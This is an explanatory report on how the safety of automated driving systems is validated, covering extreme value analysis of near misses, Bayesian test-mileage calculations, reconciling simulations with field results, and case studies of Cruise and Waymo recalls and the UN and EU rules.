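A field test without a collision can still provide information about collisions, because the car may have come close to one. Extreme value theory is a branch of statistics that uses the largest values in a dataset to estimate how often even larger ones will occur. Engineers use it to design sea walls, for example, by extrapolating from ten years of measured sea levels to the highest level they should expect in a hundred years.

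To apply it to driving, a team needs a measure of how close each situation came to a collision. One is the brake threat number, the braking a car needs to avoid a collision divided by the braking it is capable of. Above 1, the car can no longer avoid the collision by braking. The team sets a threshold u, such as 0.5, and keeps only the peaks above it. It then fits a generalized Pareto distribution, a standard model for values above a high threshold, and extrapolates to 1:

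collision rate = rate of peaks above u × [1 + ξ(1 − u)/σ]^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ describes how far the peaks typically exceed the threshold. The shape ξ describes how quickly larger peaks become rare, and the extrapolation is very sensitive to it. Suppose a fleet records 250 peaks above 0.5 in 250,000 km, and σ is 0.08.

| Shape ξ | Estimated distance per collision |
|---|---|
| −0.2 | No collision is possible |
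| −0.1 | 18 million km |
| 0 | 520,000 km |
| 0.1 | 130,000 km |

With 250 peaks, the usual 95% margin of error for the shape parameter ξ is about ±0.11. If the best estimate is −0.1, the data are also compatible with values near −0.2 or 0. The fitted scale usually changes with the shape, which narrows the range somewhat, but a single figure without a confidence interval would be almost meaningless. A lower threshold would supply more peaks, but many would come from ordinary braking and might follow a different pattern. Åsljung (2017) says in *On Safety Validation of Automated Driving Systems using Extreme Value Theory* that finding a good threshold can be difficult in practice and often depends on experience.

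In *Validation of Collision Frequency Estimation Using Extreme Value Theory*, Åsljung and colleagues tested the method on 250,000 km of human driving, so that they could compare its estimates with crash statistics. The estimates for rear-end collisions were reasonable compared with those statistics. This is a good result for such a short distance, because a count of zero collisions in 250,000 km could rule out only a rate above one per 83,000 km.

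The agreement is less conclusive than it appears, because the researchers could fit the distribution in two ways. When they used only a few of the most extreme peaks, the drivers seemed significantly safer than average. Åsljung attributes this to their training as test drivers. That is plausible, but it means the comparison could not show which fit was right. The developer of a new ADS would have no reference to compare against, and so even less basis for choosing between the fits.

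The choice of threat measure also affects the result. In *Comparing Collision Threat Measures for Verification of Autonomous Vehicles*, Åsljung, Nilsson and Fredriksson found that a measure based on when a collision becomes unavoidable was more robust than one based on the collision itself. *Using Extreme Value Theory for Vehicle Level Safety Validation* (2017) confirmed this on the full 250,000 km.

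Two cars with the same time-to-collision can be in different degrees of danger if their speeds differ. Suppose each is 1.5 seconds from hitting a stationary obstacle and can brake at up to 8 metres per second squared. At 50 km/h, a car must brake at 4.6 metres per second squared to avoid the obstacle, so it can stop in time. At 100 km/h, it would have to brake at 9.3, so it will hit the obstacle. The brake threat number, which is the required deceleration divided by the maximum available, is 0.58 for the first car and 1.16 for the second. If equal values of a measure don't represent equal danger, a curve fitted to them mixes harmless situations with collisions that braking can't prevent.

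More recent work applies the method to new data. In *Vehicle-Level Safety Validation of AD/ADAS Systems via Extreme Value Analysis*, Wu, Rahrovani and colleagues (2026) use the brake threat number and field data from Volvo cars to estimate the average time between failures, with confidence intervals. They choose the threshold by optimising several criteria at once. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026), a review, describes two studies by Anis and colleagues that extrapolate from near misses in automated vehicles' sensor data to crash risk on roads in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. The later one, from 2026, also covers near misses with roadside structures. Both of Anis and colleagues' studies estimate how dangerous the roads are rather than how safe an ADS is.

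### Do near misses and crashes have the same causes?

Extrapolation works only if collisions are more extreme versions of the recorded near misses. This assumption is reasonable for human drivers who follow too closely or look away for a moment. For example, a driver who has a near miss when braking half a second late may crash when braking a full second late.

An ADS can fail in ways that produce no near misses first. Suppose its late braking leads to one collision per 10 million km, and the near misses predict this correctly. Suppose also that once per million km its perception misses a pedestrian and the car hits them without braking. The true rate is then 11 collisions per 10 million km, 11 times the estimate. Near misses are even less informative if the team calculates the threat from the car's own sensor data. A pedestrian the car never detected has no brake threat number, so even a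 very close pass wouldn't be recorded as a near miss.

An independent camera or lidar would help with this. Most pedestrians whom the car fails to detect are probably not directly in its path, and the extra sensor could record the close passes. With enough events of each kind, the team could then analyse missed detections and late braking separately instead of fitting one curve to both. Åsljung lists the effect of sensor errors, other types of collision and the transfer from human to automated driving as topics for further research.

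Near misses can also overstate the risk of an ADS. An ADS that reacts faster than a human and deliberately brakes later may often reach a high brake threat number without being likely to crash.

Such figures need checking against actual crashes. *Evaluating the safety of autonomous vehicle–pedestrian interactions* (Alozi and Hussein, 2022) predicts 2.3 to 3.7 collisions with pedestrians per million kilometres of automated driving, based on recordings from the US and Singapore. At that rate, Waymo's cars would have hit at least 1,000 pedestrians in their first 437 million driverless kilometres. They had about 183 crashes of all types with a reported injury. The vehicles, streets and dates differ, so the estimate could still be right for the original data, but it clearly doesn't apply to automated vehicles in general.

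### Why disengagements are a weaker measure

A disengagement is a transfer of control from the ADS to a human driver. Companies that test in California have had to report disengagements, and these reports have been among the few public sources of data on test vehicles. Disengagements are far more common than crashes, so their rate is easy to estimate. But the rate depends on how cautious the safety drivers are as well as how good the software is. A company could halve it by telling its drivers to wait longer before they take over, which would make the tests more dangerous.

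Most disengagements would not have ended in a collision. Suppose a fleet has 100 of them, and one prevented a crash. If engineers fix the causes of 90 of the harmless ones, the disengagement rate falls by 90% and the risk of a crash stays the same. A brake threat number is better because it at least measures how close the car came to a collision.

A company can still use disengagement counts to plan its tests, by forecasting the next few months' disengagements and using the forecast to decide how many test drives to schedule. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and Flynn, 2019) fits software reliability growth models to 51 months of Waymo's data. These models describe how failures become rarer as engineers fix faults. *Planning Reliability Assurance Tests for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) uses two years of Californian data for a similar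 purpose.

A small number of field tests can't support a claim about deaths or injuries. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) argues against basing safety decisions directly on a trend in test results. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) says that reliability doesn't always improve from one version to the next, so each version needs some road testing of its own.

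### Counting what the team already knew

The zero-failure formula leaves out what a team knew before testing. A Bayesian analysis expresses that knowledge as a prior, which assigns probabilities to the possible failure rates, and updates those probabilities with the test results. "95% confidence" then means a 95% probability that the failure rate is acceptable, given the prior and the results. The zero-failure formula can't provide this probability.

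When the data contain few or no failures, the prior can decide the answer. Nobody can justify an exact probability for every possible death rate, and a curve chosen for mathematical convenience may be much too optimistic. Zhao and colleagues therefore use conservative Bayesian inference. The team makes only a limited statement, such as "we are 90% confident that the death rate is no more than a tenth of the human rate". The method then finds whichever prior consistent with that statement gives the least favourable conclusion.

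For a record without failures, it is easy to see what that prior is. The team has confidence θ that the rate is at or below its engineering goal ε, and it needs to show that the rate is below a limit p. The least favourable prior puts all of the confidence exactly at ε, the worst rate that meets the goal. It puts all of the doubt just above p, where an unsafe car is most likely to have a clean record anyway. To reach a final confidence of c, the car must then drive

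miles = ln[c/(1 − c) × (1 − θ)/θ] / (p − ε)

without a failure. The table gives the results for the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, a goal of one tenth of that rate and a final confidence of 95%.

| Confidence before driving that the goal is met | Miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 10% | 524 million |
| 50% | 300 million |
| 80% | 159 million |
| 90% | 76 million |
| 95% | None |

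The zero-failure formula requires 275 million miles. Strong prior evidence can cut that distance by almost three quarters, but a team that starts with even odds saves no miles. The method adds to prior confidence without checking it, so a team that is wrongly 95% confident would not have to drive at all (last row).

A single death changes the calculation considerably. Zhao and colleagues also assume a minimum failure rate, since a tyre can burst however good the software is, and give 10⁻¹⁵ deaths per mile as an illustration. With that minimum, their theorem implies that a team with 90% prior confidence would need about 1.6 billion miles after one death, compared with 435 million under the zero-failure approach. The difference arises because the least favourable prior now puts the team's confidence at the minimum rate, where a death would be almost impossible, so the death counts heavily against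 the team's belief. A higher minimum, if the team could justify one, would reduce the distance.

The prior confidence can come from several kinds of evidence. Zhao and colleagues mention simulation, the formal verification of simple safety subsystems that can bring the car to a stop, and the record of earlier systems that passed similar checks. Simulation counts only as far as the team can trust the simulator. Suppose a clean set of simulated results would justify 95% confidence if the simulator is accurate, and would leave the team at 50% if it isn't. If the team is 80% sure that the simulator is accurate, its prior confidence is

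0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.86

The car then needs to drive 115 million miles. If field tests of the main assumptions raise the team's trust in the simulator from 80% to 95%, the prior confidence becomes about 0.93 and the distance falls to 40 million miles. A few hundred well-chosen test runs could replace 75 million miles of driving. These probabilities are hypothetical, though, and the team would find it hard to defend the difference between 80% and 95% to a sceptical regulator.

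Betschinske and colleagues similarly object to Bayesian methods in general, because there is no standard way to turn expert judgement or data from earlier vehicles into a prior without adding uncertainty that nobody can measure. Until a method is accepted, they recommend a neutral prior, which doesn't reduce the amount of testing needed. Conservative inference partly addresses this objection, because the team has to justify only one number instead of a whole prior distribution.

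Like the zero-failure formula, the calculation assumes that failures occur independently. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extends the method to correlated results by including the assessor's confidence that one result makes the next more or less likely to be the same. When the software is updated or the vehicles move to a new city, Zhao and colleagues use a joint prior for the failure rates before and after the change. A team can then carry over part of its old record if it can justify a belief about how the two rates are related.

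### What each method assumes and can conclude

| Method | What it adds to the field tests | What it assumes | What it can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-failure formula | Nothing | Representative, independent driving with unchanged software | An upper limit on the failure rate |
| Control variates | Simulated runs of more scenarios | Representative scenarios; the gain depends on the correlation | A more precise average, such as the typical gap |
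| Sparse control variates | A correction based on simple driver models | A realistic model of ordinary traffic | A crash rate in that modelled traffic |
| Extreme value theory | Measured near misses | Collisions are extreme versions of those near misses | An estimated collision rate before any collision |
| Disengagement trend | Counts of human takeovers | Drivers and policies stay the same | A forecast of disengagements, for planning |
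| Conservative Bayesian inference | Evidence from before the drive | The stated prior confidence is justified | A probability that the failure rate is acceptable |

Betschinske and colleagues assessed ten ways to reduce the distance a vehicle must drive, including extreme value analysis, Bayesian statistics and the replay of old recordings. None is both widely accepted and fully worked out, and none can completely replace field operational testing. The researchers think extreme value analysis is especially worth developing because studying near misses also teaches engineers how the system behaves.

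For a team with only a few hundred tests, control variates are the safest choice, because a poor simulator makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. They are also the least informative about deaths. Extreme value theory and conservative Bayesian inference can address rare, severe events, but the conclusion then depends on an assumption that a few hundred tests can barely check. The team can check it later with data from a fleet. If near misses predict one collision per 5 million km, the next 15 million km should have about three collisions. Ten would be very unlikely to happen by chance, and the team would have to conclude that the extrapolation was wrong or that something about the driving had changed.

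## What happens when a field result contradicts the simulation?

Suppose the simulated lidar detects a pedestrian at 40 metres in rain, but in the proving-ground test the real lidar first detects the dummy at 20 metres. Changing one number in the simulator is the quickest response, but it assumes the simulator is wrong and doesn't address earlier results that relied on the 40-metre figure.

A careful team reproduces the discrepancy, finds the fault and corrects it. It then reruns every simulated result that depended on the false assumption, and returns to the field to test cases it didn't use for the correction.

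### Finding the fault

The team first repeats the approach in the same conditions, because a single late detection could be a fluke. It then replays the recorded lidar data through the same software on a workstation. If the software again detects the dummy only at 20 metres, the cause lies in the data or in how the software interprets them. If it detects the dummy at 40 metres, the team should suspect the car's computer, which may have been too overloaded to process all the data in time.

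The table lists five places where the fault could lie.

| Possible fault | What it could be in the rain test | How the team can check |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | The sprinklers delivered 25 millimetres per hour, not 10 | Measure the rain along the whole path, and the distance with a second instrument |
| Vehicle | This car's lidar has a dirty cover | Repeat the run with another car |
| Simulator | The lidar model scatters too little light in rain | Compare real and simulated reflections at several distances and rain rates |
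| Scenario set | Every simulated pedestrian wore a light, dry coat | Simulate a dark, wet coat |
| Assumed frequency | Pedestrians step out in such rain ten times as often as the team assumed | Count encounters in recordings of ordinary traffic |

Checking the field measurement usually takes little effort, and it keeps the team from changing a simulator that was right. But engineers are more inclined to question an instrument when they dislike its result. A team that recalibrates its equipment only after failed tests will discard some real failures and keep some false passes, so it should make the same checks after a pass.

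Several faults can also occur together. To check whether late detection explains the whole difference, the team can rerun the simulation with the measured detection distance of 20 metres. The simulated car should then hit the pedestrian at about 28 km/h. If the real car hit the dummy at 35 km/h, late detection explains only part of the difference. Braking at about 3.8 metres per second squared, instead of the assumed 5, would account for the rest.

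### Cruise's pull-over manoeuvre

A real collision can expose a false assumption that no test had targeted. On October 2, 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who landed in front of a driverless Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car braked but ran over the pedestrian before stopping. It then tried to pull over and dragged the pedestrian about 6 metres at up to 12 km/h.

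Cruise described the defect in a recall report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. The car's collision detection software had registered a side impact, so the car pulled over when it should have stayed where it was. Two assumptions had failed, that the car could reliably tell what kind of collision it had been in and that it could safely pull over without first confirming that nobody was underneath.

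Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and changed the software so that the car would remain stationary after such a collision. It estimated that, without the change, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. By the zero-failure formula, a fleet would need to drive 30 million to 300 million miles for a 95% chance of encountering one. A team that had thought of the situation could have staged what happened after the impact in an afternoon, with a dummy under a stationary car. The recall report does not show whether Cruise had ever simulated it.

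The public record does not show whether the correction worked. California had already suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and the company had not resumed driverless service when its owner, General Motors, stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024.

### Correcting the error and rerunning old results

In the rain example, correcting the lidar model makes the simulator more accurate but does not make the car safer. The simulated car now hits the pedestrian too, so the developer also has to change the vehicle or its operating limits, for example by fitting a better sensor, excluding steady rain from the ODD, or lowering the car's speed in rain. At 40 km/h the car needs about 18 metres to stop, which leaves 2 metres to spare. However, if surrounding traffic is doing 50, other drivers are more likely to overtake the car or follow it closely, so the developer has to recheck its assumptions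 about them.

According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo's cars might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads. NHTSA also recorded that by April 20, 2026, the company had tightened its weather limits and updated its maps as an interim restriction while it developed a final remedy. This restriction works only if Waymo can tell where and when water will collect.

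Waymo tracked the November 18 storm in advance and reduced its San Francisco fleet, but one car still blocked a flooded intersection and another became disabled, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. The two cases show that a forecast is a weak substitute for a car that recognises deep water. They happened on city streets, so they don't show that the restriction failed on faster roads.

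Once the team has a correction, it looks for every simulated result that relied on the old value. This is straightforward only if the team stored each result with its model versions and assumptions. The correction does not change every pass or fail verdict. With detection at 20 metres, the simulated car still stops in time from any speed up to about 43 km/h, so passes at 30 km/h remain passes with a smaller margin. Some failures may also become passes. If such a false alarm had led the team to make the car brake harder, the team should reconsider that change as well.

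The team should also find out where the wrong number came from. If its engineers calculated the 40 metres by applying a formula for the effect of rain to a dry-weather figure, then every other distance calculated with that formula is doubtful, including those for cyclists and road debris, even though no field test has contradicted them.

### Fixes that fit only the known cases

A team that has found ten failures will naturally work until the car passes all ten. This can produce a car that handles those ten cases and little else, a problem known as overfitting.

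A perfect score on the known cases is weaker evidence that a fix works when engineers have tried many versions of it. Suppose they try 20 versions, each of which would succeed in only 80% of situations of this kind. Each version has an 11% chance of passing all ten known cases (0.8^10), so the chance that at least one of the 20 does so is about 90%, if their results are independent. The team will release that version with a perfect score, and it will still fail in one new situation out of five.

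Engineers can overfit a simulator to a field result. If a lidar detects a dark coat in rain at 20 metres, a shorter distance than simulated, the rain may scatter more laser light than the model assumed, or the coat may reflect less. Engineers can adjust either setting until the simulated run matches the real one. The two corrected models then give different predictions for a dark coat in dry weather and for a light coat in rain. Those are the cases to test next, because another run with the same coat in the same rain would fit both models.

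The usual protection, as with calibration data, is to withhold some cases from the engineers who write the fix and replace any they later study.

Waymo's freeway driving in 2026 may be an example of this problem. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six cars in Phoenix that drove in April past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had operational measures in place, including better awareness of closures. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo said the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both.

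The company halted freeway driving again and recalled 3,871 vehicles. The new software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them more priority and slow the car when it might be in one. Freeway driving began to resume on June 25, and *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) reported that the service would return to Bay Area freeways around the end of July.

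In November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo from the state's freeways. The department said that three Waymo cars had entered an active closure on Highway 101, and cited "recurring incursions" despite the corrective actions, according to Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026). Waymo said that nobody had been hurt there and that no car had hit anything. The company then stopped freeway driving in every market, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

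The company also recalled its whole fleet of 4,488 driverless vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (Hale, 2026) reported that vehicles had entered closed lanes 11 times and that there was no final remedy yet.

The assumption that the car would recognise a closed lane and stay out of it failed each time, and it still failed after two rounds of correction. Overfitting is one possible reason, since closures vary widely in their signs, cones and layout. But the cars may also have driven many more freeway miles after the summer, and without the mileage figures nobody outside Waymo can tell whether the error rate fell. The June recall report does not describe what the company simulated, either before the incidents or to check the remedy.

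### How much evidence survives a software change

An old version's record doesn't automatically apply to corrected software, so developers use two methods to avoid starting again. In regression testing, they rerun earlier tests on the new version to check that nothing has stopped working. In impact analysis, they trace which components and safety case claims depend on the changed part to find out which evidence they have to renew.

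If engineers change only the brake controller, earlier lidar range measurements should still be valid, but earlier stopping distances are not. The effects of retraining a neural network are harder to limit, because retraining can change the network's response to any input, including inputs that no regression test covers.

*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2021) examines how much confidence past operation can justify when a company follows the common practice of starting on a small scale and expanding as long as nothing goes wrong. It calculates the chance of completing the next stretch of driving without an accident, rather than estimating a failure rate.

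A simplified version of the calculation shows the idea. Suppose the team has a justified confidence θ that its car is so safe that accidents are negligible. If that belief is wrong, the car has some unknown accident rate λ. After T kilometres without an accident, the probability of an accident in the next t kilometres is

(1 − θ) × [e^(−λT) − e^(−λ(T + t))] ÷ [θ + (1 − θ) × e^(−λT)]

Since nobody knows λ, the team uses the value that gives the highest probability. This worst-case value lies between the extremes, because a very dangerous car would probably have had an accident already, and a slightly dangerous one will probably complete the next stretch without one. The table shows the result when θ is 90%.

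| Accident-free driving so far | Highest probability of an accident in the next stretch |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| As long as the next stretch | 2.6% |
| Nine times as long | 0.4% |

A modest record is therefore enough to support a small next step, which is easier than proving a very low accident rate. The method is related to conservative Bayesian inference and, like it, relies on an initial confidence that the team must justify.

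A software update greatly weakens the result. Suppose the car has driven nine times the length of the next stretch, and the team is 95% sure that the update has not made it less safe. If the update has made it less safe, the old record no longer applies, and in the worst case the car is almost certain to have an accident. The upper limit on the chance of an accident over the next stretch therefore rises from 0.4% to about 5.4%, nearly all of it due to doubt about the update. More miles with the old version would hardly lower that limit. The team should focus on the impact analysis and release the new version to a few cars first to build its own record.

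### School buses in Austin

An update can also change the effect of code that nobody has edited. In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus and stay stopped while its red lights are flashing and its stop arm is out. Waymo's cars have a feature that keeps them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025, the company released software with a new method for predicting other road users' intentions. Cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus then sometimes classified themselves as blocking it and drove on while children could still be crossing.

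Waymo gave this account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The old feature had not caused this behaviour before. The false assumption was that it would remain harmless when its input from the prediction software changed. An impact analysis of the prediction software alone would have missed the error, because it appeared in the feature that used the predictions.

On September 22, Waymo's monitoring recorded one of its cars slowing to 5 mph for a school bus and then passing it. A separate incident in Atlanta led NHTSA to open an investigation in October. Because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week at the time, NHTSA inferred that earlier incidents were likely.

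The Atlanta incident also prompted the Austin school district to review footage from its bus cameras. The district's bus drivers had not reported any Waymo cars, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. It was therefore essential to have a record that didn't depend on the developer's sensors or on people noticing a problem.

Waymo installed a correction across its fleet between November 5 and 17, 2025, after what it called "successful validation", and filed a recall for 3,067 vehicles in December. The recall report does not describe the simulations behind that validation or what the company had simulated before the August release.

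In its letter of November 20, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), Austin ISD counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, or about 1.5 a week. Five occurred after Waymo wrote on November 5 that updates were in place. In one, a car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. These five violations do not clearly show whether the correction worked, because some cars did not receive it until November 17.

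In early December, the district offered Waymo its buses and a parking lot. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reported that two Waymo cars spent four hours with seven buses from different manufacturers. In a statement quoted in FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*, Waymo said that the two sides had collected data on different light patterns and conditions. Waymo also reported "material improvement" since its software update.

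Such data can help a car recognise an active school bus. But the recall report traced the problem to a later decision about whether the car was blocking the bus, and a parking lot without ordinary traffic is a poor place to test that decision.

The district recorded five more violations afterwards, bringing its count to 24 by mid-January. Excluding the holidays, that period covered about five school weeks, in which the earlier rate would have produced seven or eight violations. Even if nothing had improved, there would be about a one in four chance of seeing five or fewer, so these figures aren't enough to conclude that the correction reduced the rate.

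At least one of the later violations had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US accident investigator, describes an empty Waymo car that stopped for a bus on January 12 and sent a remote assistant a query about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant, in Michigan, wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past, as did five human-driven vehicles during the same stop. The false assumption this time was that the assistant would answer correctly. The car could have passed a regression test for the original defect, because it stayed stopped until it received the wrong answer.

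In November 2026, NHTSA opened a formal review of whether the correction was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified took place after Waymo had finished installing it. This could have happened even if the weekly rate of incidents had fallen, because the faulty release had been in wide use for only about two months before the correction, and the period afterwards may be much longer.

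Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes that the total is confidential and that a review is not a finding of failure. It also quotes Waymo as saying it has received no citations since March. If Waymo's statement is accurate, the behaviour probably improved eventually, though not with the first correction. However, a lack of citations is weaker evidence of improvement than a lack of violations would be, and vehicles encounter fewer school buses when schools close for the summer.

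### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, a new version of the software runs on a car's computer and receives live sensor data, but a human or the old version drives. Engineers log what the new version would have done. This lets them test it on real roads, in real weather and traffic, without exposing anyone to its mistakes.

Shadow mode can reveal the kind of error found in the August release. While the old software kept a car waiting behind a school bus, the new version would have issued a command to drive on, and the log would have shown the bus's lights still flashing. That first wrong command would have been enough for engineers to spot the error. The recall report does not show whether Waymo ran the release in shadow mode.

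Shadow mode also suits assumptions about perception, as in the earlier example of logging how far away a camera detects cyclists in low sun.

Shadow mode is much weaker for anything that develops after the first decision, because other road users never react to the new version's choices. If the new version would have moved into a gap in the next lane, the driver behind might have braked, sounded the horn or closed the gap, but the real car stayed in its lane and the other driver did nothing. Shadow mode is also open-loop, so the live data soon stop matching the position the car would have reached under the new version's control. If the new version would have braked at 5 metres per second squared and the real car kept a constant speed, then after two seconds the real car is 10 metres ahead of where the new version would have put it. The team still needs closed-loop simulation or track tests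 to find out how a manoeuvre ends.

When the two versions disagree, the new one isn't necessarily wrong. Engineers have to judge which was right, and if they examine only disagreements, they will miss every case in which both versions made the same mistake.

### Watching the assumptions after release

Some assumptions become false only after a company has released its cars, because traffic, weather or the size of the fleet changes. UL 4600, a US safety standard for automated products, therefore calls for safety performance indicators. Koopman, who led the early work on the standard, describes an indicator as a measurement with a threshold that ties it to a claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is in doubt, even if nobody has had an accident.

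| Assumption in the safety case | Indicator | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| The lidar detects adults at 33 metres or more in the permitted rain | Share of pedestrians in rain whom the lidar first detects closer than that, despite a clear view | More than 1 in 1,000 |
| Pedestrians step out in steady rain twice per million km | Number of such encounters | 10 or more in 2 million km |
| The car waits until a school bus has retracted its stop arm | Number of early departures | One |
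| Remote assistants answer within 30 seconds | Share of requests that wait longer | More than 1% in any 15 minutes |

An indicator that tracks whether a simulation assumption holds in the field can reveal a problem much earlier than a count of collisions. For example, if the simulation assumed that the lidar would detect pedestrians from farther away, a first detection at 20 metres shows that the assumption has failed, even if the pedestrian stays on the pavement and no collision occurs.

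The thresholds need to allow for chance variation. The second assumption predicts an average of four encounters over 2 million km, and if it is correct, ten or more would occur less than 1% of the time. A lower threshold would reveal a wrong assumption sooner but cause more false alarms. If a company tracks 200 indicators, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm every month, its engineers would have to investigate about ten false alarms a month and might start to ignore them.

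The table uses 15-minute periods because an average over a whole month would hide a short failure. Suppose a company handles a million requests for remote assistance a month and normally answers in 10 seconds. If 2,000 requests wait ten minutes each during one bad evening, the average wait for the month rises by little more than a second.

The first indicator also needs a camera or another independent record to include pedestrians the lidar never detected. In Austin, the school district's bus cameras provided an independent record.

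### The San Francisco power failure

On December 20, 2025, a power failure affected nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and then take turns. Sometimes a car also asked a remote assistant to confirm that it could go. Waymo had introduced these checks during its early deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages, according to its *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

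The assumption that an assistant would be free to answer promptly held while requests arrived more or less independently, but not when the power failure caused many cars to ask at once. Such a system can fail suddenly once requests exceed the assistants' capacity. In a hypothetical case where assistants can answer 40 requests a minute, waits are short if 35 arrive each minute. If 50 arrive, the queue grows by ten every minute, and after an hour it holds 600 cars, the last of which will wait 15 minutes. A simulation of one car at one dark junction would not reveal this problem, because it would assume a prompt answer.

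Waymo (2026) described the events in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. Requests rose far above their usual volume from about 5 pm, and some cars waited at dark junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars operated in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which a car could not proceed without outside help. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of these stops, so staff or others had to retrieve a car manually in fewer than 64 cases.

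Waymo notes that some of the 1,593 stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. It knew of two cases in which emergency workers had to move a car themselves. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that Waymo's representative declined to give the number of stalled cars at a hearing in early January, citing trade secrets. Waymo later released the figures voluntarily. In the part of the filing about the outage, it does not say whether it had ever simulated a power failure on this scale.

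Waymo made two main changes. An internal alert, much like a safety performance indicator with a short time window, now warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly rise. The company can also mark an area as blacked out, so cars there need less confirmation.

Both changes address the cause that Waymo identified, but its January 30 filing contains no evidence of how they would perform in another large outage. The company could test the alert and its staffing without another outage by feeding December's requests into the current system at their original times, with the number of requests scaled up to the current fleet.

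If Waymo's cars ask a person for confirmation less often when a blackout has knocked out traffic signals, they will spend less time blocking junctions, but nobody will be able to stop a car that misjudges a junction without asking. Waymo would therefore need to measure how closely its cars come to other traffic at dark signals, as well as how long they wait.

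## What do standards and regulators require?

Before a driverless car goes on sale, a regulator can ask its manufacturer for two kinds of physical tests: tests of the car itself, and tests showing that the simulator predicts what the car does. The European Union requires both. New UN rules also require both, but leave more of the physical testing to the assessor's judgement. US federal law requires neither before sale. Under most of these rules, the manufacturer and the assessor decide how closely simulated and real results have to agree.

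| Framework | Legal force in December 2026 | Real-world evidence required before release |
|---|---|---|
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | In force | A minimum list of track and road tests, plus physical tests that validate the simulator |
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Due to take effect at the end of January 2027 | The manufacturer's own track and road tests, a credible simulator, and any tests the assessor adds |
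| UN Global Technical Regulation No. 26 | Adopted, but each country has to write it into its own law | Much the same as Regulation No. 185 |
| China's GB 44721-2026 | Published, in force from 1 July 2027 | Standardised test scenarios, on top of the UN's mix of simulation, track and road |
| US federal rules | Voluntary guidance only | None specific to an ADS |
| ISO and UL standards | Voluntary | Whatever the developer's safety argument needs |

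### The UN method and the rules of 2026

Most of the new rules build on the New Assessment/Test Method (NATM), developed by a working party of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). The method starts from scenarios that describe what an automated driving system may encounter within its operational design domain. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (Op den Camp and de Gelder, 2025) lists its five pillars: simulation, proving-ground tests, public-road tests, an audit of the manufacturer's procedures and tools, and monitoring after release.

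A manufacturer could apply all five methods to the pedestrian in the rain. It would simulate the 100 scenarios, measure the lidar's detection distance with a dummy and sprinklers, and drive in real rain. An auditor would ask where the 40-metre figure came from. After release, the cars would log the distance at which the lidar first detects pedestrians in rain. Any of the last four steps could show that the 40-metre figure is wrong.

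The method was only guidance until 2026. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2024), part of an online catalogue of vehicle regulations, summarises a July 2024 proposal that turned the guidance's recommendations on simulation into draft legal provisions. The UN's vehicle standards forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving on 24 June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The rules are set out in two parallel texts because countries belong to two different treaties, as the legal blog post Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains.

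UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose members recognise one another's type approvals. A national authority grants a type approval after checking a vehicle model, and the manufacturer may not sell the model before then. The United Nations (2026) notified members of the draft regulation on 30 July 2026. The regulation takes effect six months after that date unless more than a fifth of members object, so no authority can approve a vehicle under it as of December 2026.

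Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement whose members include the United States and China. Members must implement the regulation through their own rulemaking, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Sidley describes the GTR's approach as "safety assurance", which relies more on the manufacturer's argument and evidence than on explicit performance limits.

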